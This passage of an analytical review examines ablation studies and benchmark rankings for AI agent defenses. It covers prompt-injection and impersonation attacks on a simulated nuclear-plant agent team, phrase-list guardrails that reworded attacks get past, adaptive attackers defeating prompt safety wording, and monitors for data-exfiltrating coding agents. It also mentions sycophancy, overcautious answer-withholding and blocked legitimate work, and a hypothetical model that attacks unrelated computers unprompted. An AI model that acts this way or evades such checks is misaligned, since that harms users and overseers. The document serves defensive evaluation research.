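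A judge with good evidence can still apply the wrong rule. After fixing their scoring program, Lu and colleagues found that it treated some harmless disagreements between measurements as serious conflicts. In these cases, it therefore marked as unsafe 39 of their agent's 40 correct decisions to apply a change. The same fault affected only 22 of 40 cases for a competing agent that checks its own answers with tools. An agent that refused to apply any of these changes would have avoided the penalty.

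This error accounts for most of the full system's 47 unsafe executions. Lu and colleagues kept the original scores so that others could reproduce them, but they disclosed the problem and drew no conclusions about conflicts from the affected group. Across all 600 episodes, their agent's unsafe execution rate is 7.8%, compared with 18.7% for the competitor. Without the affected group, the rates are 1.7% (8 of 480 episodes) and 18.5% (89 of 480), so the gap grows from about 11 percentage points to about 17.

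## Why a component can help one model and not another

Researchers normally run an ablation study with one model, as PACE's developers did with Qwen-3.8-27B. An owner who changes models, or whose provider updates the current one, has to decide whether the results still apply. This problem is older than agents. In one evaluation campaign, the word database WordNet helped some text-analysis systems and hurt others.

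One reason results may not carry over is that a guardrail can only stop attacks that would otherwise succeed. Suppose 40% of attacks on the email assistant succeed with one model and 2% with another, and the input filter works equally well with both, stopping three quarters of those attacks. The filter then lowers the attack success rate by 30 percentage points with the first model and by 1.5 with the second.

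In this example, the filter's benefit varies in size, but the filter never does harm. *NRT-Bench* makes the stronger claim that the same defense can lower the attack success rate for one model and raise it for another.

### A simulated control room

In NRT-Bench, five agents run a nuclear power plant simulated in text. One has final command, two operate the reactor and turbine sides, one does minor work in the field and one is a safety advisor. The same language model plays all five roles. As the agents act, a program updates the plant's 14 measured quantities, such as coolant pressure, by fixed rules.

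Attackers outside the team send it messages, for example while posing as a manager or a supplier. A session lasts up to ten messages, and after each one the attacker receives a short summary of what the message triggered. The attack succeeds if the plant loses any of six critical safety functions, such as the ability to remove heat from the core. A program checks this from the plant's state, not from what the agents wrote.

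The developers tested GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in two scenarios, steady operation and an accident with a small coolant leak. In each scenario, they ran the team with and without the advisor, and with the optional guardrails all on or all off. Each model therefore had eight arms of 72 sessions, minus a few sessions lost to simulator errors. The advisor could report concerns but had no veto of its own.

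The ten optional guardrail layers include a two-person check for high-impact actions, a signature check on incoming messages and a rule that agents must cite a procedure. The tenth turns on the others. Even with all ten off, a program that stands in for a human supervisor still has to approve the riskier actions.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded with the guardrails off and on. Changes are in percentage points.

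| Scenario | Advisor | GPT-5.4-mini, off → on | Change | Claude Haiku 4.5, off → on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Present | 18.1% → 1.4% | −16.7 | 33.3% → 43.1% | +9.8 |
| Steady | Absent | 26.4% → 20.8% | −5.6 | 38.2% → 33.3% | −4.9 |
| Accident | Present | 40.3% → 29.2% | −11.1 | 33.3% → 33.3% | 0 |
| Accident | Absent | 23.6% → 29.2% | +5.6 | 40.8% → 44.4% | +3.6 |

The developers emphasize the first row, where the guardrails nearly eliminate successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini, but attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeed more often. With the guardrails on, the two models' attack success rates differ by a factor of about 30.

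The paper's text wrongly attributes the third row's 11.1-point drop to the accident scenario without an advisor. In the results table, the drop is in the arms with an advisor, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate rises by 5.6 points without one.

### How much of the reversal could be chance

In the first row, successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini fell from 13 to 1, a clear drop of about 3.5 standard errors. Successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24 to 31, which is only about 1.2 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from roughly −6 to +25 percentage points, so the guardrails could have made Claude Haiku 4.5 anything from slightly safer to much less safe.

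The guardrails' measured effects on the two models differ by about 26 points, with a standard error of 9.3. This difference is an interaction in which one of the "parts" is the model. It is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. The results therefore support the claim that the effect depends on the model much better than they support the claim that the guardrails harm Claude Haiku 4.5.

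Even the first claim needs some caution, because the developers singled out this row for its size. The result would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the table's four rows, but the standard error is probably a little too small, because each arm consists of 36 types of attack run twice, and two sessions of the same type are unlikely to be fully independent. The developers also ran each arm with a single random seed, and they describe the largest figures as "motivating rather than definitive".

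The other rows provide little support. With no advisor, the guardrails affect the two models almost identically in both scenarios. In the accident scenario with an advisor, the gap between the models is 11 points, or one standard error. Averaged over all four rows, the guardrails lower GPT-5.4-mini's rate by 6.9 points and raise Claude Haiku 4.5's by 2.1. That 9-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive at best.

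The developers make a similar claim about the advisor. In steady operation with the guardrails on, adding the advisor lowers GPT-5.4-mini's rate from 20.8% to 1.4% and raises Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3% to 43.1%. But this comparison reuses the two arms that produced the striking guardrail result, so it isn't independent evidence.

In the three other settings, Claude Haiku 4.5 does 5 to 11 points better with an advisor. The largest increase from adding the advisor is for GPT-5.4-mini in the accident scenario without guardrails, where the rate rises from 23.6% to 40.3%. That increase is about 2.2 standard errors, which makes it stronger evidence of harm than the rise for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it is one of eight such comparisons. On average, the advisor lowers the rate by about 3 points for both models. A buyer who read only the highlighted result might remove the advisor from a team that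 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the full grid gives no good reason to do so.

### Guardrails that need structure and an advisor that is a model

The developers offer two explanations for the differences between the models. The first is that many of the guardrails act only on structured output, such as a formal request for an action or a citation of a procedure. The developers suggest that Claude Haiku 4.5 expresses more of its harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which the guardrails don't detect. The email assistant would have the same problem if it checked only the recipient field and the model wrote the address in the body of a request.

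This is a plausible reason why the guardrails would help Claude Haiku 4.5 less, but it doesn't explain why they would make matters worse, since a guardrail that misses everything leaves the attack success rate unchanged. The explanation is easy to test because the benchmark logs every message. The developers could measure what share of each model's harmful decisions are in structured form, then repeat the comparison with both models required to use the same format.

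The second explanation is that the advisor is itself a language model, and its judgment depends on which model it is based on. The developers report that, in the logs, the advisor based on Claude Haiku 4.5 approves many requests from people who falsely claim authority, while the one based on GPT-5.4-mini vetoes them. The advisor's judgment may matter most when the guardrails are on, because they include its veto channel. This fits the table, where the two models' results differ only in the rows with an advisor.

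The two models also didn't have the same defense, because one model plays all five roles and replacing it changes both the operators and the advisor. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Claude Haiku 4.5 is a worse operator, a worse advisor or both. Researchers could find out by running GPT-5.4-mini operators with a Claude Haiku 4.5 advisor, and then the reverse. If the advisor is the problem, the owner can buy a different advisor and keep the operators.

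The developers also switched all ten guardrail layers on or off together, so nobody can attribute the drop for GPT-5.4-mini to the signature check, the two-person check or any other layer. They credit one layer, a hard-coded lock on forbidden alarms, with keeping the success rate of attacks that try to hide a certain alarm below 15% for both models. But those rates combine the arms with and without the lock, so they don't show what the lock contributes.

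### The same attacks for every model

Over the whole grid, attacks succeed in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. This difference is about five standard errors, far too large to be sampling error. The paper describes the attack workload in the first row as identical for both models, but only the catalog of strategies was the same. The attacker wrote new messages for each model and adjusted them to the team's reactions. The gap therefore reflects how well the attacker adapted to each model as well as how robust each model is.

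To remove this difference, the developers replayed 149 recorded sessions against four models, sending each the same messages in the same order. The first two models switched places in the ranking.

| Model | Successful attacks in the grid | Successful attacks in the replay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23.7% | 11.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | not tested | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | not tested | 11.4% |

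The reversal in the replay doesn't show which of the two models is safer. The difference of 2.7 points is 17 successful attacks against 13, and McNemar's test gives a p-value between 0.5 and 0.6 no matter how the sessions overlap. But Claude Haiku 4.5's change from clearly worse to about the same does need explaining.

This is probably partly because a recorded attacker can't react. If the team answers differently than in the original session, the attacker's next message may no longer fit the conversation. An attacker who found good ways to follow up on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers would lose that advantage in a replay. The developers also filtered the recorded sessions, for example by dropping those with fewer than three attacker messages, so the replay has a different mix of attacks from the grid.

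The recordings may also be unfair to one model. Some come from attacks on a particular earlier defender, probably GPT-5.4-mini. The replay contains no sessions from the arm with the advisor and all guardrails in steady operation, because every recorded attack there had clearly failed. That fits GPT-5.4-mini's 1.4% in that arm but not Claude Haiku 4.5's 43.1%. If the earlier defender was GPT-5.4-mini, the other three models faced attacks developed against a competitor.

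Because of the missing arm, the replay also can't confirm the most striking result in the grid. It doesn't measure the guardrails' effect in the other arms either, because each session ran only in the configuration in which it was recorded, so sessions with the guardrails on contain different attacks from those with the guardrails off. The benchmark's software should allow a better experiment that replays every session against every model, with and without the guardrails. For 149 sessions and four models, that would take 1,192 runs.

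The four models' failures in the replay overlapped about as much as unrelated failures would. Of the 149 sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four, so the developers describe the models' vulnerabilities as nearly disjoint. But if each model failed independently at its own rate, about 55 sessions would be expected to defeat at least one model and 0.02 to defeat all four. With only one run per session, some of the differences may also be luck.

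The models may still have different weaknesses. Attackers who falsely claimed authority succeeded in 7 of 31 sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 2 of 31 against Qwen3.5. Those who used time pressure succeeded in 4 of 48 sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 8 of 48 against Qwen3.5. If these differences hold up in larger tests, a guardrail that verifies senders would help GPT-5.4-mini more, and one that slows down urgent requests would help Qwen3.5 more.

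### A reviewer that raises some scores and lowers others

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) uses much larger samples to study whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, the part of a harness that divides a task into several calls to the model. Gringras also described the study in a LessWrong post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The study was preregistered, meaning that Gringras published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. The plan included a test of whether a scaffold's effect differs between models, so the question wasn't prompted by the results.

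Six models answered 2,617 questions in four configurations, producing 62,808 records. In the first configuration, the model answers directly. In the second, it can reason in steps and use three simple tools. In the third, it drafts an answer, reviews the draft as a critic for unsafe, biased, flattering or incorrect content, and may then revise it once. In the fourth, map-reduce, it splits the question into smaller ones, answers those separately and combines the results. The questions test social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes.

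Gringras analyzed 60,112 of the records after exclusions. Most of the excluded records were 2,000 answers that were labeled as Gemini 3 Pro but came from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The mix-up affected the early results. In the LessWrong post, all three scaffolds reduced sycophancy by 2.1 to 2.5 points on average, but the reductions in the corrected paper are 0.3 to 2.1 points.

The critic is the closest of the three scaffolds to a safety component. Adding it lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points on average, within the 2-point margin Gringras had declared negligible in advance. The averages for individual models vary more.

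| Model | Safe answers without a scaffold | Change with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −3.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −3.9 |

With about 2,600 questions per configuration, the gain for Llama 4 and the losses for GPT-5.2 and Mistral are each about three standard errors, even in an unpaired comparison. These results are considerably better evidence than the NRT-Bench grid that the same component can raise one model's safety score and lower another's.

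On the questions about bias, the losses came from those that the text answers. With the critic, the models' accuracy on these fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Other questions describe two people and ask something the text doesn't answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Accuracy on those rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic checks for bias, which probably makes the models withhold answers they should give. These withheld answers count as unsafe in the scoring, but an owner might call them excessive caution, the same kind of problem as the blocked work in PACE.

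The effect of a review also depends on how many mistakes there are to find. In a further experiment with 300 questions on truthfulness, Gringras gave the models strict instructions to look for common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 69.0% with direct answers to 87.7% for Llama 4, but only from 98.3% to 98.7% for Opus 4.6, which had almost no room to improve. Strict instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. Because a review can also spoil right answers, its net effect depends on both how often a model is wrong at first and how easily it gives up a correct answer.

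Map-reduce produced the largest reversal. Opus 4.6 gave the non-sycophantic answer to 49.0% of the sycophancy questions when it answered directly and to 32.2% with map-reduce. Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Both changes are larger than five standard errors. The average over the five models with usable data changed by only 0.4 points, so anyone who saw only the average would conclude that map-reduce makes no difference to sycophancy.

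Gringras's analysis suggests a possible cause. When a model splits up a question, it sometimes copies the user's political views or values into the smaller questions. Opus 4.6 did this for about half of the questions and Llama 4 for about a quarter. In those cases, both models usually agreed with the user. In the other cases, Llama 4 resisted agreeing far more often than when it answered directly, while Opus 4.6 resisted about as often. But Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions in which a model repeats the user's views may be harder.

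Some of the loss that map-reduce caused on other benchmarks came from the test format. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, and map-reduce rarely passed the answer options to the calls that worked on the smaller questions. On a sample of questions about bias and truthfulness, repairing the scaffold to pass the options along recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4.

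The study is weaker evidence about agents than its size might suggest. The models answered questions and never acted on email, files or a plant, and nobody attacked them. Each scaffold also had its own instructions, so the results apply only to those implementations. Gringras built the test software mainly with the help of Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and discloses this as a conflict of interest. The other models still differ from one another when Opus 4.6 is left out.

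### Dependence on the attack

A component's effect can vary just as much when the model stays the same and the attack changes. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes a monitor for agents that write software. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the monitor lowered the attack success rate by 60 percentage points (95% confidence interval 46 to 74) when the attack came through a compromised agent. When agents colluded, the measured change was zero (interval −14 to 14). Each arm had only 50 runs, so the monitor may have a modest benefit against collusion, but not one close to 60 points.

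Other defenses in the study also have specific limits. One uses a second model to summarize text before the agents read it. This removes planted instructions but preserves the content of a harmful task. Another adds a warning to the agents' instructions, which makes them refuse misuse more often but doesn't help if those instructions are malicious. But on a set of attacks against web-browsing agents, each of the four defenses lowered Qwen3-235B's attack success rate from 36% to between 7% and 10%. A developer who tested only on that set would have no reason to prefer one defense over another.

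A guardrail can also work consistently across models and still depend on the attack. *ChannelGuard* (2026) presents a set of checks for teams of agents. Its check on tool output blocked every tested attack that came through a tool, with all five models. Without the checks, sometimes the provider's own filter stopped the attack, sometimes the model did, and sometimes the model behaved inconsistently. The check's measured contribution would therefore differ between models, even though the check did the same thing each time. But the checks relied on a fixed list of phrases, and reworded attacks got past them with every model.

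Tests that use a fixed set of attacks show only how a component performs against those attacks. If testers collected the attacks before a guardrail existed, none of them was designed to get around it. The guardrail will therefore probably look better than it would in use, where attackers can see what fails and try something else.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a test with 100 trials per arm in which safety wording in the prompt lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4.1-mini from 100% to 1%. An automated attacker that never saw this wording then revised its attempts and eventually found a version that succeeded on all 120 tasks in a new set. That version later stopped working on the same model, perhaps because the provider had changed something. All three results are correct measurements of the same defense on the same model, taken with different attacks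 or at different times.

The same researchers had earlier found what looked like a perfect reversal between two models. One defense protected GPT-4.1-mini but hardly helped GPT-5.1, and a second did the opposite. They no longer rely on this result because they couldn't find the records of the individual trials. In a later test, they found wording that worked for several models, including GPT-5.1, but they still recommend validating a defense on each model.

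Adaptive attackers make an ablation more realistic but harder to interpret. They write different messages for each arm, so the cases are no longer paired and testers need more cases. The comparison is also fair only if the attacker has the same number of attempts and the same feedback in every arm. A team that can run both kinds of test could use fixed attacks to compare the arms precisely, then let an adaptive attacker try the full system and the one or two variants that the owner might install.

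## What goes wrong when ablated variants are ranked as systems

An ablated variant's rank can be wrong even when every score copied into the ranking is correct. One common reason is that the variant and its competitors were tested on different cases.

### Scores from different cases

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for monitors of coding agents. It consists of step-by-step records of agents at work. In some records, the agent starts to act harmfully partway through, for example by sending secret data to an outside address. A good monitor raises the alarm soon after that point and stays silent if the agent does nothing wrong.

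The main results come from 216 records based on incident templates that the developers didn't use to build the detectors. Most of the ablations use a larger set of 1,278 records, which gives more precise comparisons, but its harmless records came from the same templates that the developers used to write their detection patterns.

Which detector raises fewer false alarms depends on the set of records. StaticGuard, a detector with 847 fixed text patterns, wrongly flags 18.6% of the harmless records in the larger set and 77.8% in the new one. LLMJudge, a language model that reads each step in context, wrongly flags 36.4% in the larger set and 5.6% in the new one. A competing detector that wrongly flags 25% of the harmless records in the new set would rank below StaticGuard if someone took StaticGuard's 18.6% from an ablation table, even though StaticGuard wrongly flags about three times as many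 of the new records.

Felicia and colleagues disclose the discrepancy and convincingly explain that the reused templates made the harmless records too easy for StaticGuard. They also say the templates made the records too hard for LLMJudge, but it is less clear why. They claim that the detectors keep the same relative order on both sets, which is true of how promptly the alarms come but not of false alarms, where the best and worst detectors swap places.

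One ablation compares language models as judges and combines both sets in a single table. The first, third and fourth rows below come from that table. The second row comes from another ablation and shows the default judge on the larger set.

| Judge | Records | False alarms | Harmful records detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 216 new | 5.6% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1,278 | 36.4% | 62% |
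| GPT-4.1-mini, zero-shot | 1,278 | 48.7% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,278 | 38.3% | 67% |

"Zero-shot" normally means the prompt contains no worked examples. On the same records, the default prompt's false-alarm rate is only 12 percentage points lower than the zero-shot prompt's, but without the second row, the examples seem to cut it by 43 points. On equal terms, Gemini 2.5 Flash has about as many false alarms as GPT-4.1-mini and detects slightly more of the harmful records, though it is slower to raise the alarm. It looks much worse when compared only with the first row. The original table marks which rows come from the new records, but people can easily leave out that mark when they copy the numbers into a list.

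*PACE* has the same problem with utility. With the same model, the complete system lowers utility from 66.7% to 33.3% on the 60 AgentDyn cases in the ablation, but only from 63.4% to 60.5% on the full benchmark. This difference can't be predicted from the undefended scores, which are close.

On the same 60 ablation cases, the complete system and the variant without path confinement differ in utility by 1.7 points, or one task. If a ranking listed the complete system's full-benchmark score of 60.5% beside the variant's ablation score of 31.7%, removing path confinement would seem to lower utility by 29 points.

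A ranking that mixed PACE's full-benchmark and ablation results on the Agent Security Bench (ASB) would wrongly place the undefended agent above PACE. On the full benchmark, the most successful type of attack works 88.5% of the time against the undefended model, and the worst figure for the complete system is 0.42%. In the ablation, however, no attack succeeds even without defenses, so the undefended agent would enter the ranking with an attack success rate of 0%.

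Chance can't explain that zero, because even the weakest of the five attack types succeeds 13% of the time on the full benchmark, and the ablation includes 280 ASB cases. The developers note that the ablation and the full benchmarks use different mixtures of tasks. They also found that six of the eight arms completed none of the legitimate ASB tasks. They can't fully explain this, so part of the problem may be how the benchmark's software scored these runs.

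### The best of many tries

An ablation that tests every combination of three parts produces eight variants. If all eight enter a ranking, their makers get eight chances at a lucky score, while a competitor with one system gets one.

The size of this advantage is easy to calculate for eight identical variants. Suppose each has a true attack success rate of 11% and faces 149 attacks, roughly the figures in *NRT-Bench*'s replay, where two models swapped places compared with the main experiment. The standard error of each score is

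√(0.11 × 0.89 / 149) ≈ 2.56 percentage points.

If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the lowest of eight scores is on average 1.42 standard errors below the true value. This gives

1.42 × 2.56 ≈ 3.6 percentage points.

The best of the eight will therefore score about 7.4% on average, although it is no safer than the others. A competitor with a single entry and a true rate of 9% would usually rank below it.

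Independence is a strong assumption here. Variants that face the same attacks share some of their luck, because an unusually easy set of attacks improves all of their scores. If the correlation between their errors is r, the advantage shrinks to

1.42 × 2.56 × √(1 − r),

which is about 2.6 points when r is 0.5. Real variants also differ in how safe they are. If one is far better than the rest, it will probably win anyway, and luck matters less. The calculation is most relevant when several variants are about equally good, which is common when guardrails overlap.

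The simplest remedy is to run the winner again on new attacks. In the example, its expected score goes back to 11%, because the luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over.

Companies have used this advantage in rankings of ordinary chatbots. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two anonymous answers. Some companies could test many private variants there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 identical variants were tested in the example with 149 attacks, the best-scoring one would look about 5 points safer than it is.

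Readers of a published ablation can see all the arms and allow for the number of tries. If someone copies only the best arm into a ranking, readers of the ranking lack that information, as users of Chatbot Arena do, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

### Settings chosen for another system

An ablated variant usually runs with settings chosen for the full system. That is correct in an ablation, but the resulting score is a poor estimate of how well a simpler system could do if designed that way from the start.

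Without its action check, the invented assistant from the first section has an attack success rate of 12% and a utility of 86%. Its makers may have set the input filter to let doubtful messages through because the action check would catch most of the consequences. Someone who planned to sell an assistant without an action check would make the filter stricter. The imaginary benchmark requires a utility of only 75%, so a stricter filter could lower utility by up to 11 points, and it might bring the attack success rate well below 12%.

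Path confinement in *PACE* is a real example. On AgentDyn, it proposed an intervention in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded tool calls (88%). The full system restores many of the blocked calls and completes some of the tasks, but with path confinement alone the agent completes none. This score is useless for judging products based on path confinement, because no developer would sell a defense that stops so many calls. A team building such a product would probably have it ask the user in doubtful cases or trust more sources of data.

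The error can also favor the variant. If the email assistant's filter uses a list of suspicious phrases taken from calls that the action check has blocked, the filter still benefits from that list after researchers switch the check off. A team without an action check would have to find the phrases some other way, and nobody would update the list as attackers changed their wording.

### A variant that beats the full system

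Sometimes an ablated variant scores better than the system it came from. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) reports this for a monitor meant to predict when a series of harmless-looking actions will end in a violation. For example, an agent might read customer records, save a summary and then email it to someone outside the company.

After each step, the monitor records the most sensitive data the agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these three inputs into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori used earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from each level to every other level. The monitor uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of a violation within the next few steps and intervenes if that chance is too high.

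The ablation removed one input at a time and measured how often the model correctly predicted the next risk level. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.4% without the input on tools, but rose to 80.9% without the input on data. If the variants were ranked by accuracy, the one that had no information about how sensitive the data is would come first.

Dhodapkar and Pishori sensibly keep the data input. They suggest that accuracy rose without it because agents that open sensitive data nearly always move on to more powerful tools at about the same time, so the two inputs are largely redundant. But they point out that the rules need the data input to tell a dangerous action from a harmless one.

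All eleven rules that assign a level above "safe" refer to the sensitivity of the data, so the rules have to change when that input is removed, and the model then predicts something different. This is a serious problem for the comparison, because prediction is easier when there are fewer distinctions between risk levels. A monitor with only one risk level would always predict the next level correctly but never warn anyone.

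For the same reason, the result only weakly supports another of the paper's conclusions, that the method isn't very sensitive to the exact rules. The evidence for this is that accuracy changes by at most 7 points when an input is missing, but a small change in accuracy means little if the two versions aren't predicting the same thing.

An owner wants to know how many violations the monitor catches in time and how many false alarms it raises. The full monitor caught 36 of 38 violations in the test and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. The ablation doesn't include these figures for the variant. A simple monitor in the same study, which flags every use of a network tool regardless of the data, raised false alarms in 56% of the safe runs, which is some reason to expect many from the variant too.

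The variant's 80.9% is still worth following up, since a monitor with two inputs might be cheaper and work just as well. Testing this would require writing new risk rules for two inputs, choosing new alarm thresholds, and comparing how well both monitors catch violations as originally defined. The comparison needs new runs, because the 72 original test runs are what made the variant look promising.

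Fresh cases can change the order in either direction. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes a defense that adapts to the attacks it encounters. The defense combines a written policy on what the agent should refuse with a set of rules that block matching commands. The table shows attack success rates for one kind of adaptive attack.

| Version | Cases the defense adapted to | New cases |
|---|---|---|
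| Policy and blocking rules | 7.3% | 12.1% |
| Policy only | 11.0% | 4.8% |

The full version comes out ahead on the cases it adapted to but behind on new ones, probably because the blocking rules overfit to particular attacks. When the defense used only these rules, it went from zero to 97 rules over five rounds. Attack success fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the cases it adapted to, but only from 28.9% to 26.5% on new cases.

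The policy-only version has a much stronger claim to being the better system than the two-input monitor, because it won on new cases and on a measure that matters to an owner. But if its makers now choose it for that reason, the new cases become part of the selection, and a fair ranking would require testing it on others.

### Lists compiled automatically

Websites that collect benchmark results from papers can turn an ablation into a ranking without anyone deciding to. Wizwand's *Agent Security Evaluation on ASB (Agent Security Benchmark)* lists eight results in order of attack success rate. The fifth and sixth are both "Global guardrail only", one for each of two models.

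The results come from *Traversal-as-Policy* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which turns records of past agent runs into a tree of steps that have worked before, so the agent can follow the tree instead of improvising. Some steps have their own safety checks, and a global guardrail checks every risky tool call, whether or not the tree covers the task. GBT-Basic is the first version of the tree, and GBT-SE is a version the developers improved by repairing its failures.

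"Global guardrail only" is therefore the system without its tree, which makes it an ablated variant. Li and colleagues use it as one, comparing the guardrail alone with GBT-SE to see what the tree adds. The eight entries on the list are four configurations of this one system, each with two models. They make more sense as the results of an experiment:

| Configuration | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, Llama 3 8B |
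|---|---|---|
| Model without the system | 64.4% | 20.4% |
| Global guardrail only | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| GBT-Basic | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| GBT-SE | 7.0% | 7.4% |

For GPT-4o, the full system lowers attack success by 57 points, and the guardrail alone lowers it by 51. For Llama 3 8B, the reductions are 13 and 9.5 points. These comparisons are hard to see in the list because it sorts both models' configurations into a single column.

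A ranking by attack success also omits the tree's main benefit, which is that the agent completes more tasks. On a test of software repairs, the guardrail alone raised the share of completed tasks from 34.6% to 38.8%, while GBT-SE raised it to 73.6%. The share of runs with a safety violation fell from 2.8% to 0.8% with the guardrail alone and to 0.2% with GBT-SE. Most of the increase in completed tasks therefore came from the tree, while the guardrail accounted for most of the drop in violations.

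The extra entries would push a newcomer down the list. Suppose another team submits a defense with an attack success rate of 12%. It would rank sixth, behind five versions of the same system. If the list included only the finished version with each model, the new defense would rank third.

Even third place would mean little unless the newcomer had faced the same kind of attack. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes an ASB setting with 400 cases, each of which pairs an agent, such as a financial analyst, with an attacker's tool whose description contains a planted instruction. Other settings attack the agent through its memory or the user's prompt, for example. In PACE's tests, attack success against one undefended model ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the setting, but Wizwand's list has a single column for all settings.

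### Tests with the safeguards off

Copying an ablated result into a ranking can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a company lets outside testers examine a new model before release, with the classifiers that normally guard against hacking switched off. In 30% of the simulated runs, the model attacks a computer unrelated to its task without being asked.

The 30% rate, measured without classifiers, helps estimate what could happen if the classifiers fail or someone gets around them. It isn't the rate for the product the company later releases, which has classifiers and may differ from the tested version in other ways. Measuring that rate requires testing the released product.

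The classifiers also may not bring the rate close to zero. They might miss an attack that no user requested if they mainly look for dangerous requests from users, but they might stop most of these attacks if they also inspect the model's actions. An ablation could settle this by running the same simulations with the classifiers on and off.

If the company's previous model made such attacks in only 5% of runs, comparing the two models is informative as long as both ran without classifiers and under otherwise equal conditions. Comparing the 30% with the score of a competitor's finished product would be unfair to the company. It would also give companies a reason to refuse such tests, because a company that never let outsiders switch off its safeguards would look safer in the ranking.

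### When a simpler version deserves a rank

A reasonable objection to keeping variants out of rankings is that buyers may never learn that a cheaper, equally safe version of a system exists. Developers tend to add parts and seldom remove them, so the best version may well be one that its makers consider incomplete.

An ablated variant sometimes completes more tasks than the full system. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests two filters, the Minimizer and the Sanitizer, separately and together. With GPT-4o under attack on a revised version of AgentDojo, the agent completed 72.6% of its tasks with only the Sanitizer and 66.5% with both filters. If the Sanitizer alone stops about as many attacks, most owners would be better off without the Minimizer.

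In StepShield, HybridGuard checks each step with StaticGuard's text patterns and passes only the uncertain ones to LLMJudge, which avoids about three quarters of the calls to the language model. But on the new records, HybridGuard detects 76% of the harmful runs with 44% false alarms, while LLMJudge alone detects 95% with 5.6%. LLMJudge alone is the better choice for an owner who can afford to run the language model on every step.

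LLMJudge also shows how a simpler version of a system can qualify for a ranking. In their main results, Felicia and colleagues treat it as a separate detector and test it on the same new records as the others, with its own prompt and model. This directly measures how it performs without HybridGuard's first stage.

The makers of any promising variant can do the same by submitting it as a complete system. They first have to decide that they would be willing to see people use it, because a version nobody would run doesn't help a buyer. They can then use development cases to choose new settings, and enter the variant under the same rules as everyone else, including the limit on attempts. PACE without path confinement would be a good candidate, since it matched the full system's attack success rates everywhere except on WASP.

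A small team may not have the resources for another full run to rank a simpler version of its system. It can still publish the ablation and describe the simpler version as promising. But if it wants a rank, the extra run is hard to avoid, because the ablation score may come from different cases than the ranked systems' scores, be high by chance, or depend on settings that nobody would choose for the simpler system.

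## How benchmarks and evaluation campaigns report ablations separately

Organizers who want to both rank systems and explain the ranking can collect ranking results and ablation results from the same teams and publish them in separate tables. The fifth Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge did this in 2009. Its systems read a short text and a one-sentence claim, then judged whether the claim followed from the text. For example, an article that calls *The Grapes of Wrath* "Steinbeck's epic novel" supports the claim that Steinbeck wrote it.

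### Compulsory ablation tests

*The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues) reports that many teams wanted to know the usefulness of each other's knowledge resources, such as dictionaries and databases of facts. The organizers therefore required each team entering to remove its resources one at a time, rerun the system on the test set and submit the results of these ablation tests with its competing runs.

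Twenty teams entered 54 runs in the main task and submitted 82 ablation tests. The organizers kept the ablation results out of the main table, where they would have outnumbered the entered runs, and summarized those that followed the rules in a separate table.

Fewer than half of the tests followed them. In 28 tests, the team removed something other than a knowledge resource, such as a preprocessing step or a threshold, and in another 16 it removed several things at once. That left 38 tests, although the rows of the summary table add up to 37.

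The rule about removing one part at a time matters because removing several together can produce a misleadingly large effect. ACL's *RTE5*, a table on the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics, lists the individual tests, including many that broke the rules. The largest effect, 6.2 percentage points of accuracy, came from a team that removed Wikipedia data, two name-recognition programs and a set of handwritten patterns together. When the same team removed only its Wikipedia data, accuracy fell by 1.2 points. However, removing parts one at a time can hide an overlap between them, as it did for two of PACE's parts on AgentDojo.

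The organizers' summary includes 19 tests of WordNet, a database of words and the relations between them. Removing it lowered accuracy in nine tests, raised it in seven and made no difference in three. Bentivogli and colleagues call such results "not really comparable" because the teams used the same resource in different ways. One team used WordNet only for synonyms, and its accuracy rose by 2 points when it removed the database. Another matched any two words connected by a chain of up to two links, and its accuracy fell by 3.2 points after the removal.

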